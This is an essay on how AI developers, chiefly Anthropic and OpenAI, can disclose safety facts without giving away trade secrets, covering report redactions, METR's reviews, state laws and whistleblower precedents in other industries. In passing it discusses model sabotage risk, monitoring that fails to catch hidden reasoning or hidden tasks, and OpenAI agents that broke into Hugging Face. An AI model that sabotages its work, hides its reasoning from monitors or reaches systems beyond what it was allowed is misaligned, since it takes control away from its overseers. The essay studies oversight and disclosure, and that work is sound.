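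Readers also need some facts about the test. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have been trained on old software flaws, so it built a new test using flaws from the previous three months. An insider who reported only "100%" would leave out that concern, even though disclosing it would reveal little about how to build a model.

Such a score, like a launch date, is most useful to a competitor before the launch. Afterwards the competitor can run its own tests, although OpenAI's figures come from a version without the safeguards in the customer version. The cause matters less here than it did for monitorability, because a hospital deciding how urgently to repair its software needs to know what attackers could do with the model, not how the model learned to do it.

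The exact method here includes the training that produced the skill, which belongs to the technical core, and the attacks the model wrote during the test, which are dangerous detail. An insider can omit both and still give an effective warning.

### When the method is the hazard

Leaving the method out of a warning does not work when the danger is that other people will use it. Suppose a researcher finds a cheap way to train a far more capable model that leaves no readable reasoning at all, and wants every developer to agree not to use it. If the researcher says only that someone has found a dangerous training method, the other developers won't know what to avoid or test for, and they may start looking for it. But they would also learn what to try from any description precise enough to define a ban.

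Recurrent depth was an easier case because it already had a name and a published literature, so critics could object to it without knowing anything about OpenAI's version. Even so, protesting publicly had a drawback, because experts who feared that Astra would set a precedent were also informing developers everywhere that OpenAI was probably using the technique.

Methods for using AI to speed up AI research raise the same problem. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted evidence about its own acceleration from an outside assessment, arguing that the evidence could accelerate other developers. In such a case, both commercial and safety reasons favor secrecy, so an outsider has trouble telling which led the company to withhold a particular detail.

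A partial solution is to restrict the result instead of the method. Redwood Research suggests that companies track how much their models can do without written reasoning, and its tests require few resources. Developers could agree on a maximum, and each could then check its own models without learning how any other company had exceeded it. OpenAI has said it will not let monitoring degrade further beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, though it did not put a number on that limit. A rule like this would cover a method that nobody outside the company knew about, but only if the harm shows up in something researchers already know how to measure.

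## How much do AI companies black out of their own safety reports?

When a company redacts a safety report, it chooses which parts of its safety reasoning to keep from competitors. Those choices are better evidence of what it regards as secret than a letter to legislators, because the company has to make them passage by passage. The evidence is still incomplete, since a company can also leave an awkward or valuable fact out of the report altogether, with no redaction to show readers that something is missing.

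Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which marks the redactions in its risk reports and has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to comment on them.

### What the state laws allow

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report on each new frontier model. The final law lets developers redact these documents on the same grounds as the July 2025 draft, chiefly trade secrets, security and public safety. In the published version, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must keep the unredacted information for five years.

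The law doesn't specify how detailed the justification must be, so "details of our training method, removed to protect trade secrets" might be enough. It also doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted text to anyone. The five-year rule is still useful because the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably seek the missing text in an investigation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's wording closely and allows redaction on much the same grounds. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is similar but also requires annual independent audits from 2028. If the audit covers redactions, an auditor with the full text might notice one that hides something embarrassing rather than commercially valuable.

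State officials also receive some information that the public does not. SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and RAISE requires confidential summaries of the same kind, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

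### Objections to the exemption

Two weeks before SB 53 became law, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined it alongside bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan. Hattingh, a doctoral student at Yale Law School writing for Lawfare, agreed that developers should be able to protect trade secrets, but objected that the bills always put secrecy first, even where the public needed the information to understand a catastrophic risk.

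An honest redaction can still make a company's safety document useless. In Hattingh's example, a developer invents a very efficient safety test that any competitor could reproduce from its basic premise. The developer could then lawfully black out the whole procedure, and nobody outside the company could judge whether the test was any good.

Companies may also redact facts that are not trade secrets. The legal definition is broad, and usually only a court can settle whether a fact meets it. Until someone challenges the claim, a company has an incentive to redact information even if it may not qualify. Most of the bills let state officials ask for the unredacted text, but California's did not. The Illinois and Michigan bills would have had an outside auditor check compliance with the redaction rules, though Hattingh doubted that auditors the developer had chosen would have the interest or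 expertise to do it well.

A copyright case against Anthropic gives some support to this worry. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) describes "an epidemic of oversealing" by both sides early in the case. The judge denied every pending request to keep documents secret, then gave the parties a second chance to redact only what was essential. This is limited evidence about safety reports, because the documents were court filings and Anthropic's opponents also asked for too much secrecy. Still, both sides apparently found they could manage with less secrecy when a judge had the power to refuse their requests.

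Hattingh proposed two changes. The first would stop companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. Companies could still redact this information for public safety, and legislators could exempt model weights outright. The second would require companies to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company's reasons and any alternative wording it offered.

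He wanted legislators to act early because of the *Monsanto* case. Under that ruling, forced disclosure is more likely to count as a taking of property if the company had reason to expect secrecy. A law that protects every trade secret in a safety document could create that expectation, which might make a stricter law harder to defend later. California enacted SB 53 without either of his changes.

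There is a good case for some exemption, because a published document reaches every competitor at once and can't be withdrawn. Developers also decide much of what goes into their safety documents, and without an exemption they would probably write vaguer ones. Charnock and colleagues add that pressure to publish unfavourable findings about internal governance could discourage companies from examining themselves closely. These reasons support letting companies redact, but they don't justify leaving the redactions unchecked. An attorney general can read a passage without showing it to a competitor.

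### Redactions in Anthropic's risk reports

In its first sabotage risk report, a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the report's redactions as relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed.

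Nearly all of the redacted material is the technical core, and the rest is research plans. METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions, agreed that the missing details would plausibly benefit competitors, and found the redactions justified on balance.

Two of the missing items did affect METR's conclusions. One was an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" behind Opus 4, meaning the computation the same performance would have required without better algorithms. The other was details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both help readers judge whether a new model might have dangerous new abilities, but they also show competitors how quickly Anthropic's methods and spending are advancing.

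METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material. The final report said that METR had received the estimate and the details, but did not include them. METR then agreed that the low-risk finding also applied to Opus 4.1, partly on the basis of redacted information that the public could not check.

The next sabotage report, on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, contained five redacted passages, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR accepted the labels, except that it said one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive, and that the public safety passage also concerned the company's operational security. That leaves three passages of intellectual property. METR was not applying the legal test for a trade secret, so the commercially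 sensitive passage could still be one.

METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would harm Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little harm to itself. The redacted material had no large influence on METR's conclusions.

METR has some reason to be accommodating to AI companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that the companies give it access and free use of their models. METR might lose that access if companies found it too difficult. However, it has still criticised Anthropic's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not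 adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of staff about how they used a model, which METR considered too small and too loosely worded to be much evidence about the level of risk.

That February section also shows why counting redactions can mislead. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But it relied substantially on internal evaluations, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and gave readers only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. By count, the section was more open than the report with five redactions, but it may well have withheld more evidence from readers.

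Anthropic's openness about redactions makes comparisons with other companies hard, because a short report with no redactions may look more transparent than a long report with five. The best comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies withheld anything important to its conclusions.

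### The November 2026 assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had far more text redacted. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The fear is that AI will help build better AI faster and faster, until people can no longer check what it is doing.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the assessment that mentions data on several stages of training and the computing power each area used. METR also saw unreleased models' test scores and forecasts for a future model.

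METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

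Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it said Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This refers to the share of important evidence removed, not the share of pages. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

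Anthropic was redacting a report written by METR, an outside reviewer. SB 53's rules on justifying redactions and keeping records apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, so METR's right to mention the gaps came from its agreement with Anthropic. A reviewer with a weaker agreement might have had to publish the same conclusions without disclosing that evidence was missing.

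Readers got a clear conclusion but could not fully check it because of the redactions. The published figures range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. The redacted evidence may therefore be less conclusive than outsiders imagine.

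Readers could still draw some conclusions from the public version. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text. Cotra's earlier essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argued that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. On that view, a trusted reviewer's verdict is a poor substitute for the evidence.

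Anthropic said that it had removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to the company on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. White did not call the material a trade secret, though a letter of this kind does not need to use the legal term.

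Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but wrote that this did not rule out showing it privately to a committee. His argument is strong. A committee that keeps a secret doesn't accelerate anyone, so the remaining danger is a leak, which Anthropic did not mention in its letter.

An Anthropic employee could have told a journalist METR's main conclusion, that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was the main cause, without revealing the computing figures. But METR had examined the data for eleven weeks and put its name to the result. An anonymous employee making the same claim would have been much easier to dismiss.

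### Disclosures with a low commercial cost

Charnock and colleagues ask what developers should disclose about the models they use for their own research and engineering, including unreleased ones. They sort the information into four categories and discuss what a company might lose by releasing each.

| Category | Example | Possible harm from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How much computing power goes to internal models | Reveals research strategy and unreleased models |
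| Usage | How long models work without human direction | Reveals methods of working, attracts scrutiny |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors its models | Exposes security weaknesses, embarrasses the company |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids | Embarrasses the company, discourages self-criticism |

The paper also warns that a company could use a competitor's weaker governance as an excuse not to improve its own. But it does not suggest that a rival could build a better model from any of the governance disclosures. Most of the harm it identifies from them is to reputation. Some details, such as which employees can use an unreleased model, may be sensitive for other reasons, and the paper suggests sharing those only with regulators and trusted outsiders.

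Four disclosures come first on the paper's list because they offer a large benefit at little risk to the company: which worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it plans to respond, the broad differences between its internal and public models, the safety measures on the internal models, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews.

The last of these is a good example of an informative fact that a company could reveal with little harm to its business. Suppose experts review only 30% of the changes that a company makes to the software that trains its models. That number would alarm anyone who fears that a model could sabotage its successor, but it wouldn't help a competitor write the software. Revealing the difference between internal and public models looks more harmful to the business. If a company disclosed that an unreleased model was far better at cyberattacks,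 competitors might move staff to the same problem. The authors suggest a way to handle related information about which models belong to the same family, which is to tell regulators first and the public after a short delay. That would work here too.

They also suggest publishing computing figures in summary form, which might have preserved some of the evidence in METR's assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company used 40 units of computing power for early training, 35 for reinforcement learning and 25 for experiments last year, and that this year's figures are 90, 110 and 50. A competitor could see from the full table that reinforcement learning had grown from 35% of the total to 44%. If the company published only the total, readers would still learn that computing power had grown two and a half times, which would help them judge whether extra hardware rather than AI explains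 faster progress. A competitor would learn how quickly the company was growing, but not which kind of training it was prioritizing.

These rankings rest on earlier research and the authors' judgement. The authors did not estimate how much staff time reporting would take, and they acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify what companies reported. But companies have already published some comparable facts. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Claude Mythos Preview model before wide internal use, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Anthropic also let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring, and he found several new weaknesses.

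### Are governance facts among the redactions?

The subjects METR names in describing the redacted passages are mostly training methods, data, differences between models and research progress. None of its descriptions mentions a skipped test, an overruled objection or a broken promise. Anthropic also prepared a redacted version of an internal team's review of the 2025 report, so it did not treat all of its staff's criticism as secret.

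This is only weak evidence that companies don't hide governance facts, because a broad description such as "commercially sensitive" could cover one. More importantly, a company that had overruled its safety team would probably leave that out of a public report from the start rather than include it and black it out, and no law or agreement would require the company to mark the omission.

METR's private exchanges with Anthropic show what kind of fact can go missing this way. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the Opus 4.6 report. It had run an automated scan of training environments, the simulated tasks in which the model learns, for incentives to seek power. METR learned from one answer that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, although staff had done a basic check of those by hand. It learned from another that an experiment on whether the model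 could carry out hidden tasks had problems with its method, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR published both facts. Neither would help a rival train a model, and the second made METR slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed faults.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a more serious example. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

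The difference mattered because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A competitor would gain almost nothing from knowing that Anthropic's estimate was "about two" rather than "less than two". The private wording presumably became public through METR's review, which Anthropic also had the right to redact. If so, Anthropic did not consider its doubts too valuable to publish in November, so it is hard to see a commercial reason for leaving them out in August.

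## How have other industries separated safety facts from trade secrets?

Under SB 53, an AI developer decides which parts of a safety document are secret, and the state may never check. Three older American rules, on industrial chemicals, air pollution and hazardous materials at work, settle more of the question in advance. Each limits what a company can hide about the harm it might do, while protecting knowledge of how it makes its products.

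### Studies of chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act governs the information that manufacturers give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about industrial chemicals. Section 14 generally forbids the agency to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but it makes an exception for health and safety studies. If a company submits a study that finds its solvent damages the liver, the agency may publish the study and its data, and can't refuse a freedom-of-information request for the study on the ground that it is confidential business information. The makers of intraocular lenses kept much of their safety data from the public by arguing that rivals would get expensive research for free, but that argument would fail under this Act.

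The agency can't use the exception to publish anything that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or how much of each ingredient a mixture contains. If a study includes such details, those details stay protected and the agency can release the rest. For example, the public might learn the dose that made laboratory rats ill, but not the temperature or catalyst that the factory uses.

A company must also do more to keep information secret under this Act than under SB 53. It must claim secrecy when it submits the information and state that it has kept the information confidential, that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and that rivals couldn't readily discover the information by reverse engineering. These statements are generally enough for some subjects, such as manufacturing processes and customers' names. For the rest, the company must also substantiate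 its claim, and the protection lapses after ten years unless the company justifies an extension.

A chemical's identity can be both a safety fact and a trade secret. A toxicologist who reads only that "a chlorinated solvent" causes tumours can't look up other research on it or find out which products contain it. But a chemist who knows the exact molecule may be able to work out how the company made it. As a compromise, a company that withholds a chemical's identity must give a generic name that describes its structure as specifically as practicable.

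Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the exception for studies covers chemical identities. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group, argued that data from a study are public unless they reveal a process or the make-up of a mixture. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2018) read the same section as intended to protect confidential identities while disclosing the studies. The current text supports the firm's reading when a molecular structure reveals the process, and Earthjustice's reading otherwise.

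The exception also covers only chemicals that are already on the market or subject to the Act's testing or notification rules. Beveridge & Diamond defend the exclusion of research chemicals, arguing that the public generally has little interest in those secrets while competitors have a lot.

### Emissions from factories

The Clean Air Act gives the public a stronger claim to companies' information. Its section on inspections, *42 USC 7414*, lets the EPA require factory owners to measure their emissions, and lets inspectors enter the premises and copy records. The public can see this information unless the owner shows that publishing it would reveal a secret method or process. Emission data are public even if they would reveal one. For example, a refinery can keep its catalyst secret, but not how much benzene it emits.

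Federal regulations define emission data as the information necessary to determine the "identity, amount, frequency, concentration, or other characteristics" of what a plant emits. The definition also covers what the plant was allowed to emit, including a description of how the plant operates if people need one to work that out.

When the public can't understand an effect without part of the recipe, the Clean Air Act makes that part public. The Toxic Substances Control Act normally keeps the recipe secret, even if this makes the study harder to understand. The agency must disclose it only if it decides that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

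Owners of major pollution sources must also certify whether they complied with the rules, how they checked, and whether compliance was continuous or intermittent. The public can see these certificates on the same terms as other records. Of the three rules, this one comes closest to making a company publish a governance fact. An AI equivalent would be a signed statement that the company ran every test its framework required, or a list of the tests it missed.

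The public can also enforce its right to emission data. Under a federal rule, someone who can't get the data from the responsible agency can ask the EPA's regional administrator for help. The administrator has 30 days to order the owner to submit the information, and the owner has another 30 days to do so.

One weakness is that it can be unclear what counts as "emission data". The EPA (2023) proposed to amend its regulations to clarify that information it collects under a particular emissions reporting rule counts. Another weakness is that information about prototypes gets more secrecy than information about working plants. If a device is only for research, or its maker has not yet put it on the market, information about it counts as emission data only where the agency needs that information to show whether a source complies with a limit, or whether a limit is achievable.

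### Hazards at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, requires chemical makers to send customers a safety data sheet for each hazardous product. A maker may leave a chemical's identity and exact concentration off the sheet if they are trade secrets, according to OSHAcademy's training course *705 Hazard Communication Program*. But it must still supply "all other available information on the properties and effects" of the substance, as the LSU Law Center's *Trade Secrets* explains. A worker can therefore learn that a fluid burns skin and gives off a toxic vapour without being told what is in it.

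That is usually enough for someone who only needs to avoid the fluid, but a doctor treating a person who has swallowed it may need the name. In a medical emergency, the maker must reveal the identity if the treating clinician decides that treatment depends on it. The Toxic Substances Control Act has a similar rule for secrets that the EPA holds, under which a doctor can get the information in an emergency and sign a confidentiality agreement afterwards. Outside an emergency, a doctor or nurse must first explain in writing why they need the information and agree not to use it for anything else.

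OSHA's division did not work well at first. The agency published the rule in 1983, and the steelworkers' union was among those who challenged it. In May 1985 an appeals court upheld most of the rule but sent back its definition of a trade secret and its limits on workers' access to secrets. OSHA (1985) revised both that November.

Manufacturers can still claim too much as a trade secret. *Hazard Communication System Citation Prevention* (2025), in the trade magazine EC&M, points out that a claim of secrecy must be "supported" but that OSHA does not define the word. When the Department of Labor announced an update in May 2024, it said that trade secrets should "no longer prevent" workers and emergency crews from learning about serious hazards, which implies that they sometimes had.

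Under the update, a manufacturer that withholds an exact concentration must give a narrow range instead, such as 5 to 10% for an ingredient at 6.2%. A representative of SOCMA, a speciality chemicals trade group, told Chemical Watch that this could have serious commercial impacts. That is plausible for a product whose value depends entirely on its proportions, though a competitor would still have to find the right figure within the range.

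### OceanGate and the untested hull

These three rules govern what companies and agencies disclose, but they give little guidance to an employee who wants to report that their company hasn't done a test. David Lochridge was in that position at OceanGate, which was building a submersible called Titan to take paying passengers to depths of 4,000 metres.

Lawyers for Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, set out his account in *Defendant/Counterclaim Plaintiffs' Answer to Complaint, Affirmative Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2018), a federal court filing. In January 2018 the chief executive, Stockton Rush, asked him to inspect the Titan before the engineers handed it over to his department. Lochridge's main objection was that nobody had scanned the carbon-fibre hull for gaps or places where the glue had not held. Colleagues told him the hull was too thick for any equipment to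 scan, and OceanGate would rely on an acoustic system to detect when it began to break. He replied that such a system might give only milliseconds of warning and couldn't find existing flaws before a dive.

The day after he submitted his report, Lochridge learned at a meeting that the maker of the viewport would certify it only to 1,300 metres. He again asked for a scan of the hull and urged the company to have an outside agency certify the vessel. According to the filing, OceanGate then fired him and gave him about ten minutes to clear his desk.

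Lochridge complained to OSHA in February, and in June OceanGate sued him and his wife. His lawyers' *Notice of Removal of Action* (2018) lists six claims, including breach of contract, fraud and misappropriation of trade secrets. OceanGate accused him of discussing job-related matters with other employees and with an outside company, Vulcan. It also alleged that he had deliberately got himself fired after it had spent $16,267 on legal fees for his family's immigration. The Coast Guard later described the lawsuit as a response to the OSHA complaint, according to CBS News.

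The court filing is public, so it shows which facts Lochridge was willing to state openly. It omits most of what a rival builder would want.

| What Lochridge disclosed | What a rival would still need |
|---|---|
| Nobody had scanned the hull | How to wind and bond the carbon fibre |
| The viewport's certified depth was under a third of the planned depth | The viewport's design |
| The company relied on acoustic monitoring | The sensors, the software and the alarm levels |
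| A one-third scale model and samples of the hull material had flaws | The causes of the flaws and how to avoid them |

The scale-model flaws in the last row come closest to a trade secret. They are negative know-how, because they are the result of a failed experiment and a company thinking of building with carbon fibre would want to know about them. Lochridge's complaint about the missing scan would have been nearly as strong without them.

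Neither of these court papers identifies a secret that he passed on or shows exactly what he told Vulcan or OSHA. Both came from his own lawyers, who had no reason to help OceanGate make its case. They denied the trade secret claim and added that OceanGate might not have properly protected any secrets it had, or that others might have easily discovered them.

The lawsuit still led Lochridge to withdraw his OSHA complaint because of the stress of the litigation, USAfrica (2025) reports. In June 2023 the Titan imploded on a dive to the Titanic, killing five people (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). By then OceanGate had replaced the hull that Lochridge inspected, so the disaster doesn't prove that he was right about that hull. But the investigators criticised OSHA for failing to follow up his complaint properly. They thought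 a proper follow-up might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic expeditions, according to The Maritime Executive.

### Theranos and the failed quality checks

Theranos, a California blood-testing company, was once valued at $9 billion because of its proprietary technology. Two employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, reported that its tests were failing quality checks, and faced legal threats. In a quality check, a laboratory tests a sample with a known result and checks whether the machine's result falls within an acceptable range.

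Federal inspectors later published the same kind of fact about the Edison, the company's own testing device. Keown (2016), in *Federal Health Regulators Release Lightly Redacted Theranos Report with More Details*, reports that in October 2014, 29% of the device's quality checks gave results outside the range that Theranos itself considered acceptable. In February 2015, its testosterone test failed 87% of its quality checks. A patient or doctor who knew those figures would have had good reason not to trust the device, but a rival would still have needed proprietary information, such as the device's design, chemistry and software, to build one.

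The inspectors also found that the laboratory had not calibrated equipment properly and that its director had not signed off on required procedures, according to G2 Intelligence's *Theranos Faces New Challenges and Increasing Federal Scrutiny*. These are governance facts. Regulators judged that some of the laboratory's failings "pose immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety", KFF Health News reported.

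The inspection shows that someone can describe this kind of danger without revealing the technology, but not exactly what Cheung and Shultz disclosed or that every allegation against the company was true. According to FDAnews, Theranos pointed out that the inspectors had made no findings about some claims in the press, including that it had cheated on proficiency tests, which check a laboratory's accuracy.

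Theranos is also a good test of what "economic value" should mean in trade secret law. Investors would presumably have paid much less for the company if they had known the failure rates, so keeping them secret may have been worth billions. Hardly any of that value would have come from keeping a useful method from competitors. The failure rates would not be a trade secret on Hrdy's reading of the statute, but on the broadest reading of "economic" they would have been one of the most valuable in the industry.

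### Thirty whistleblowers

Two famous disputes are too few to show how often a warning contains a company's secrets. The most relevant larger study is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which used a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, come from 15 industries and include Lochridge's. For each case, the researchers filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report.

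Beri and Baker's paper does not report whether the information that whistleblowers passed on was proprietary. The closest finding is that at least 90% of them had "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing, defined as knowing its general scope and nature. Someone who knew that a company was committing mass fraud would qualify even without knowing the amount. This fits the idea that general knowledge is often enough for a warning, but the finding covers what whistleblowers knew rather than what they disclosed. Only six of the cases (20%) were about safety violations. Another 20% came from intelligence, where secrets are more likely to be classified than commercial.

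Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Fear of legal consequences was a deterrent in at least five cases, and it was unclear whether it was in another 13. The effect of such fear is probably larger than the sample shows, because the sample includes only people who went ahead and whose reports succeeded. It leaves out any employee who kept quiet after receiving a letter about trade secrets.

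### How far the comparison with AI goes

The older rules suggest that a law can separate a technology's effect from its recipe, even in industries where the recipe is very valuable. Of the four levels of detail in a technical warning, the effect and its measured size are the easiest to publish, and the exact method is the easiest to protect. The rules also show that most of the trouble will be with the kind of cause, which falls in between, like a chemical's identity. A generic name such as "chlorinated solvent" describes a chemical without fully identifying it, much as "recurrent depth" described the kind of cause for OpenAI's Astra without giving the exact method.

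The comparison is weaker for measurements of a hazard's size, because AI has fewer standard tests. The EPA can prescribe how, where and how often a factory samples its emissions, so people can interpret a figure such as ten tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and compare it across plants, without knowing the manufacturing process. AI developers design many of their own evaluations, so a score can be hard to interpret without a description of the test, which the developer may also regard as a secret.

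The U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information* makes the objectives, methods and results of tests on registered pesticides available to the public. A similar rule for AI would let outsiders judge whether a test was any good, but it would also let rivals copy the test. Developers might also have to replace published questions, since a model could learn the answers in training.

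A larger difference is that the two environmental laws let the EPA obtain records that companies keep from competitors and the public, and judge whether a claim of secrecy is justified. No AI regulator in the United States routinely receives a developer's full safety file. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their safety documents but not to submit it. A refinery worker who reports excess emissions can point inspectors to records that the law lets them copy, but without a report from an AI employee, officials may have no way to learn that a test was skipped.

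The environmental rules are also weakest before a product reaches the market, because they give research chemicals and prototype devices extra secrecy. That may be reasonable for a few grams of a new compound in a laboratory, but an AI developer can run an unreleased model on thousands of chips and give it access to the company's own systems, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A law that copied this exemption would miss the models that worried the OpenAI and Anthropic staff who spoke to Axios.

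## Can a company forbid or punish disclosure of facts that are not trade secrets?

OceanGate sued David Lochridge for breach of contract as well as for misappropriating trade secrets. Even if a judge had decided that "nobody has scanned the hull" was not a trade secret, the contract claim could still have gone ahead. An employee of an AI company who reveals only facts about its governance could likewise be sued for breach of contract, and could also lose shares or a job without any lawsuit.

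Confidentiality clauses usually cover all non-public information that an employee learns at work. Under such a clause, the training recipe, the skipped evaluation and the overruled objection are all confidential. To win a contract claim, the company has to show that the employee made an enforceable promise to keep the fact quiet and broke it. It doesn't have to show that a rival could use the fact.

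### A lawsuit, lost equity or dismissal

Suppose a researcher tells a journalist that the company skipped a test, and says nothing else. If the company sued for breach of contract, it could probably prove the breach, but to recover much money it would have to show how much the disclosure had cost it. It might instead ask the court to forbid further disclosures. Either way, the lawsuit would publicise the allegation, and the researcher's lawyers could demand internal documents about the test.

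A sensible company might therefore threaten to sue but never do it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that the fear of a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement could discourage an employee from disclosing information even if the company would eventually lose.

The company might also be able to cancel the researcher's shares or block their sale. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which can be worth far more than an employee's savings. If the share agreement allows either step, the company doesn't need a court's permission, and the researcher would have to sue to get the money back. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who want to raise concerns, advises insiders to check for such terms before reporting anything.

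Dismissal is the easiest of the three for the company. Most American employment is at will, so either side can end it at any time, for any reason the law doesn't forbid or for no reason. The company doesn't have to prove that the fact was a trade secret, or even that the researcher disclosed it. A researcher who challenges the dismissal has to show that the real reason was unlawful, such as retaliation for a report that a statute protects. A company's own promise not to retaliate may be little help. AIWI points out that internal policies don't usually create enforceable rights when the employment contract preserves the company's discretion.

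### Limits on confidentiality clauses

The law doesn't let companies enforce every confidentiality clause as written. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of investment markets, forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 to settle a case about a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed an internal investigation without permission from the company's lawyers, even though the SEC knew of no one the form had silenced.

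This rule could cover a report about a skipped AI test if the company had told investors that it ran every test, since misleading investors can be fraud. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it wouldn't help someone who went to a newspaper. As AIWI notes, the Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the statute behind the rule, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so it doesn't cover an employee who complains only to executives.

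The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay, hours or working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. They may discuss these subjects with each other and often with the press. In 2023 the board that enforces the Act ruled that an employer may not even offer a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, though the board often changes its position when its membership changes. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, so it probably wouldn't protect the head of a safety team.

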